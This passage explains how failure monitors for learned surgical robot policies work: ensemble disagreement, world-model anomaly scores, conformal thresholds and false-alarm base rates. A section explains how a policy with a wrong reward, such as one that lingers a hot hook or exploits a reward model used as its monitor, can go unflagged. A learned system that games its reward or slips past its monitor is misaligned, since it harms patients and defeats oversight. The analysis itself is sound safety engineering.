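A second design needs no examples of errors. Developers train several policies on the same data from different random starting points. The policies tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can serve as a warning.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, used five networks that had learned in simulation to pull tissue into a chosen shape. The robot makes the average $\hat{\boldsymbol p}$ of the five proposed movements $\hat{\boldsymbol p}_i$, and the disagreement is

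$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\boldsymbol p})=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol p}_i-\hat{\boldsymbol p}\rVert^2.$$

The size of the disagreement hardly differed between successful and failed attempts. Its change over the first step was much more informative, because the disagreement usually fell further in successful attempts. The team used 30 trials to choose a threshold, and the robot asked for help whenever the disagreement fell by less than that.

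In 40 further trials on chicken and beef, many of them deliberately difficult, the policy would have failed 21 times on its own. The monitor caught 19 of these failures and raised 4 false alarms in the other 19 trials. Because a person finished the task after each alarm, the failure rate dropped from 52.5% to 5%. The decision came at the first step, early enough for almost any response. A second threshold, on the instrument's rotation, caught one more failure but increased false alarms from 4 to 9.

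The team then applied the same thresholds to a task with two arms. The position threshold led to seven requests for help in ten trials, only one of which was necessary. The rotation threshold, which had performed worse with one arm, led to no mistakes. A tester could not have known in advance which threshold would transfer.

### Comparing what happens with what should happen

Policies can agree with each other while the robot fails, for instance when a needle slips out of the gripper. A third design therefore checks whether the robot's movements have their usual effect. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a model on successful demonstrations alone. It works as follows:

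1. A network compresses each camera picture into a small grid of numbers.
2. Given four recent pictures and the next four commanded movements, the model has learned a transformation that turns random noise into the compressed picture that would normally follow.
3. When the real picture arrives, the monitor runs the transformation backwards. A normal picture ends up close to the centre of the noise, and an abnormal one further away.
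4. The score is the squared distance from the centre, $r=\lVert\hat\epsilon/\sigma\rVert^2$, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the end point and $\sigma$ the spread of the noise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The tests covered two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two tasks on a physical da Vinci robot, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube. With a camera on the instrument, the monitor caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of failures and raised no false alarms. An ordinary endoscope sees the tissue from further away than a camera on the instrument, so a monitor using one could have a detection rate closer to 46.2%.

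Huang and colleagues also adapted the disagreement method to their tasks, using three policies. It caught 32.2% of the failures at the same 2.5% false-alarm rate. Their own monitor did better on failures they staged (98.7%) than on those the policy produced by itself (87.8%), which are the failures that matter in use.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Simulated blood on the camera took 0.07 seconds to detect, a dropped needle 0.44 seconds, and a needle in an unfamiliar starting position 3.4 seconds. Adding the drivers' 2.8 seconds to the average gives 3.8 seconds before a person begins to respond.

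### Setting the threshold

Huang and colleagues set their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only successful runs:

1. Record $N$ successful runs of the policy and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the tolerable chance of a false alarm in a successful run.
4. Use the peak at position $\lceil(N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.

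With 19 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the position is $20\times0.95=19$, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If a twentieth run succeeds under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

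The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the team might have recorded. For a single set, there is a $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. A lower $\alpha$ requires more runs, at least 99 for a rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, so a monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures.

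Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the peaks in patients with healthy gallbladders average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so that a threshold of 13.3 gives 5% false alarms. If inflammation raises the average to 13, about 44% of successful operations on inflamed gallbladders will set off the alarm. Retraining the policy can also shift the scores, so the team has to recalibrate after every update.

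The label "successful" can also be wrong. If the robot burned the duct in one of the 19 runs and nobody noticed, that run may have the highest peak and set the threshold. The monitor would then not raise an alarm if the robot caused the same burn in a later operation.

### When most alarms are false

Detection rates like those above look good partly because the tests contain so many failures. In Thompson and colleagues' 40 trials, 19 of the 23 alarms were real. Failures in surgery should be much rarer. Suppose a robot fails in 1 of 1,000 operations, and its monitor catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other operations. These would be the results for 100,000 operations.

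| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 95 | 5 |
| No failure | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are real. A surgeon who supervises 200 operations a year would get about four false alarms a year and one real alarm about every five years.

Even this may be optimistic, because Huang and colleagues measured false alarms over single short tasks, and SRT-H divides its part of a gallbladder removal into 17 tasks. If each task had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 29% of operations would have at least one, and about 1 alarm in 300 would be real.

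A surgeon who has learned that the alarm is nearly always wrong may look up more slowly, finish another job first or ask someone to switch it off. Any of these would lose the time the monitor had saved. A false alarm can also do harm directly. In Levendovics and colleagues' driving test, collisions rose in the second scenario, where the alarm was false and a car was approaching in the other lane. The oncoming car was probably the main reason, though.

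Thompson and colleagues include this harm when they choose a threshold. They minimise

$$\text{missed failures}+P(\text{harm}\mid\text{false alarm})\times\text{false alarms}.$$

If 1 false alarm in 400 leads to an injury, the 1,998 false alarms cause about five injuries, as many as the five failures the monitor misses.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Guaranteeing that with conformal prediction would take more than 1,000 successful runs. Another option is to raise an alarm only when two monitors both detect a failure. If their errors were independent, two monitors like the one above would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms in 0.04% of operations without a failure, so 69% of alarms would be real. But monitors that watch the same scene tend to make the same mistakes, and the pair can't catch more failures than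 the weaker monitor catches alone. When Huang and colleagues required both cameras to show a failure, the false alarms disappeared but detection fell from 95.6% to 45.6%.

Developers can also reserve the loud alarm for high scores and have the robot slow down without an alarm at lower scores. Running the monitor silently during ordinary surgery can give a first estimate of its false-alarm rate, although the rate may change once the robot makes the movements.

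### Why a wrong reward may not set off an alarm

These monitors detect unusual or uncertain behaviour, so they may miss a policy that has learned a wrong reward well. For example, the gallbladder policy that lingers over the liver because heat dries the surface may do so routinely and with low uncertainty.

Limits on position and grasper angle will not catch a lingering hook, because its position and angle are normal. Disagreement among five policies trained on the same reward won't reveal the error either, because all five will linger. A model like that of Huang and colleagues compares about eight pictures at a time, which cover less than a second of video on their physical robot. The hook stays still as commanded, and the tissue in the pictures barely changes, so the model's error score may remain low. If the developers calibrate the threshold on the policy's own runs, and those runs count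 as successes because they look clean, the monitor will treat lingering as normal.

Using a reward model as the monitor can make this worse. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model that estimates from video how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for a person if the estimate falls steadily over the last 75 steps and ends at least 0.05 below its peak, or if it shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps. On four simulated household tasks, the best settings reached at least 0.96 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that did not.

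In that system, the reward model is used only to determine when to ask for help, and the policy learns from the corrections people make. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for exploiting the model's errors. It would if the gallbladder robot's developers trained the policy on their learned reward and then used the same reward to monitor it. Because that reward scores the deep burn above the careful run, the monitor would miss the harm, and further training would favour the behaviour it misses. The monitor could also mistake a cautious pause to look for the duct for a stall and set off an alarm.

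A second reward model fitted to the same comparisons would have the same error, and software that checks compliance with the learned 3-millimetre limit cannot detect that the limit is too loose. Li and colleagues also point out that their method reacts only after signs of failure appear, which limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse.

### Measuring heat and force directly

All three designs work from positions or pictures. A monitor is more likely to catch a wrong reward or constraint if it directly measures what causes the injury, using a sensor that was not used in training. A temperature probe beside the duct would detect heat from the hook at 3.1 millimetres, even if the constraint permits that distance. The monitor can add the heat dose so far to the dose the duct will receive during cooling, and cut the current before the total reaches the limit. With a force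 sensor, it can also stop a pull that is about to tear the gallbladder.

Some of this protection doesn't require a learned component. In the earlier heat example, a circuit that cuts the current after 3 seconds keeps the dose at the duct below 15 equivalent minutes, even when the duct warms by 5 °C a second. The circuit should also track the total time the current has been on over the last minute or so, because ten short touches in a row can deliver as much heat as one long one.

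| Fault | Monitor based on movement or video | Heat or force sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward omits heat | Probably silent | Can catch it |
| Reward is wrong on unfamiliar tissue | May catch it, because the pictures are unusual | Catches it only if heat or force becomes excessive |
| Constraint is too loose | Probably silent | Can catch it |
| Policy loses track of the duct | Good chance of catching it | May react only at contact |

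Sensors have limited coverage. A probe on the duct gives little information about the liver 2 centimetres away, an infrared camera measures only the surface, and an unusual second duct may have no probe at all.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

Most robots respond to a fault by freezing, which can itself injure a patient. If the tissue is bleeding, a frozen robot lets the bleeding continue and may block the surgeon's instruments. The safe response depends on what the robot is doing at that moment.

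| Situation | Danger of simply freezing | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Hot hook near the duct | The hook and the tissue stay hot | Cut the current and back away along the path just taken |
| Grasper pulling on the gallbladder | Breathing adds to the pull and may tear it | Reduce the pull but keep hold |
| Instrument pressing on a bleeding vessel | Little at first, but letting go would restart the bleeding | Keep the pressure steady and call the surgeon |
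| New bleeding that hides the view | Blood loss continues | Cut the current, clear the way and hand over at once |

Developers have to write and test these responses in advance. The responses should not rely on the learned policy or the camera that may have caused the alarm. For example, backing away along a known path needs only the instrument's recorded positions. Tests should start from the situations in which alarms actually occur, including smoke, an awkward arm position and a half-closed clip. Since more than 95% of alarms may be false, each response also has to be safe for the patient when nothing has gone wrong.

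The fallback must keep the patient stable until a person has control, which could take 10 seconds or more if the handover resembles the one in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*. Part of that delay came from lining up the hand controller with the robot, which would be faster if it were automatic. The operator in that study completed 19 of 20 manual repairs and failed the other when the robot collided with itself while the operator was concentrating on the tool. A surgeon who takes over therefore needs to see the position of every arm, which instruments are holding tissue, and whether the current is on.
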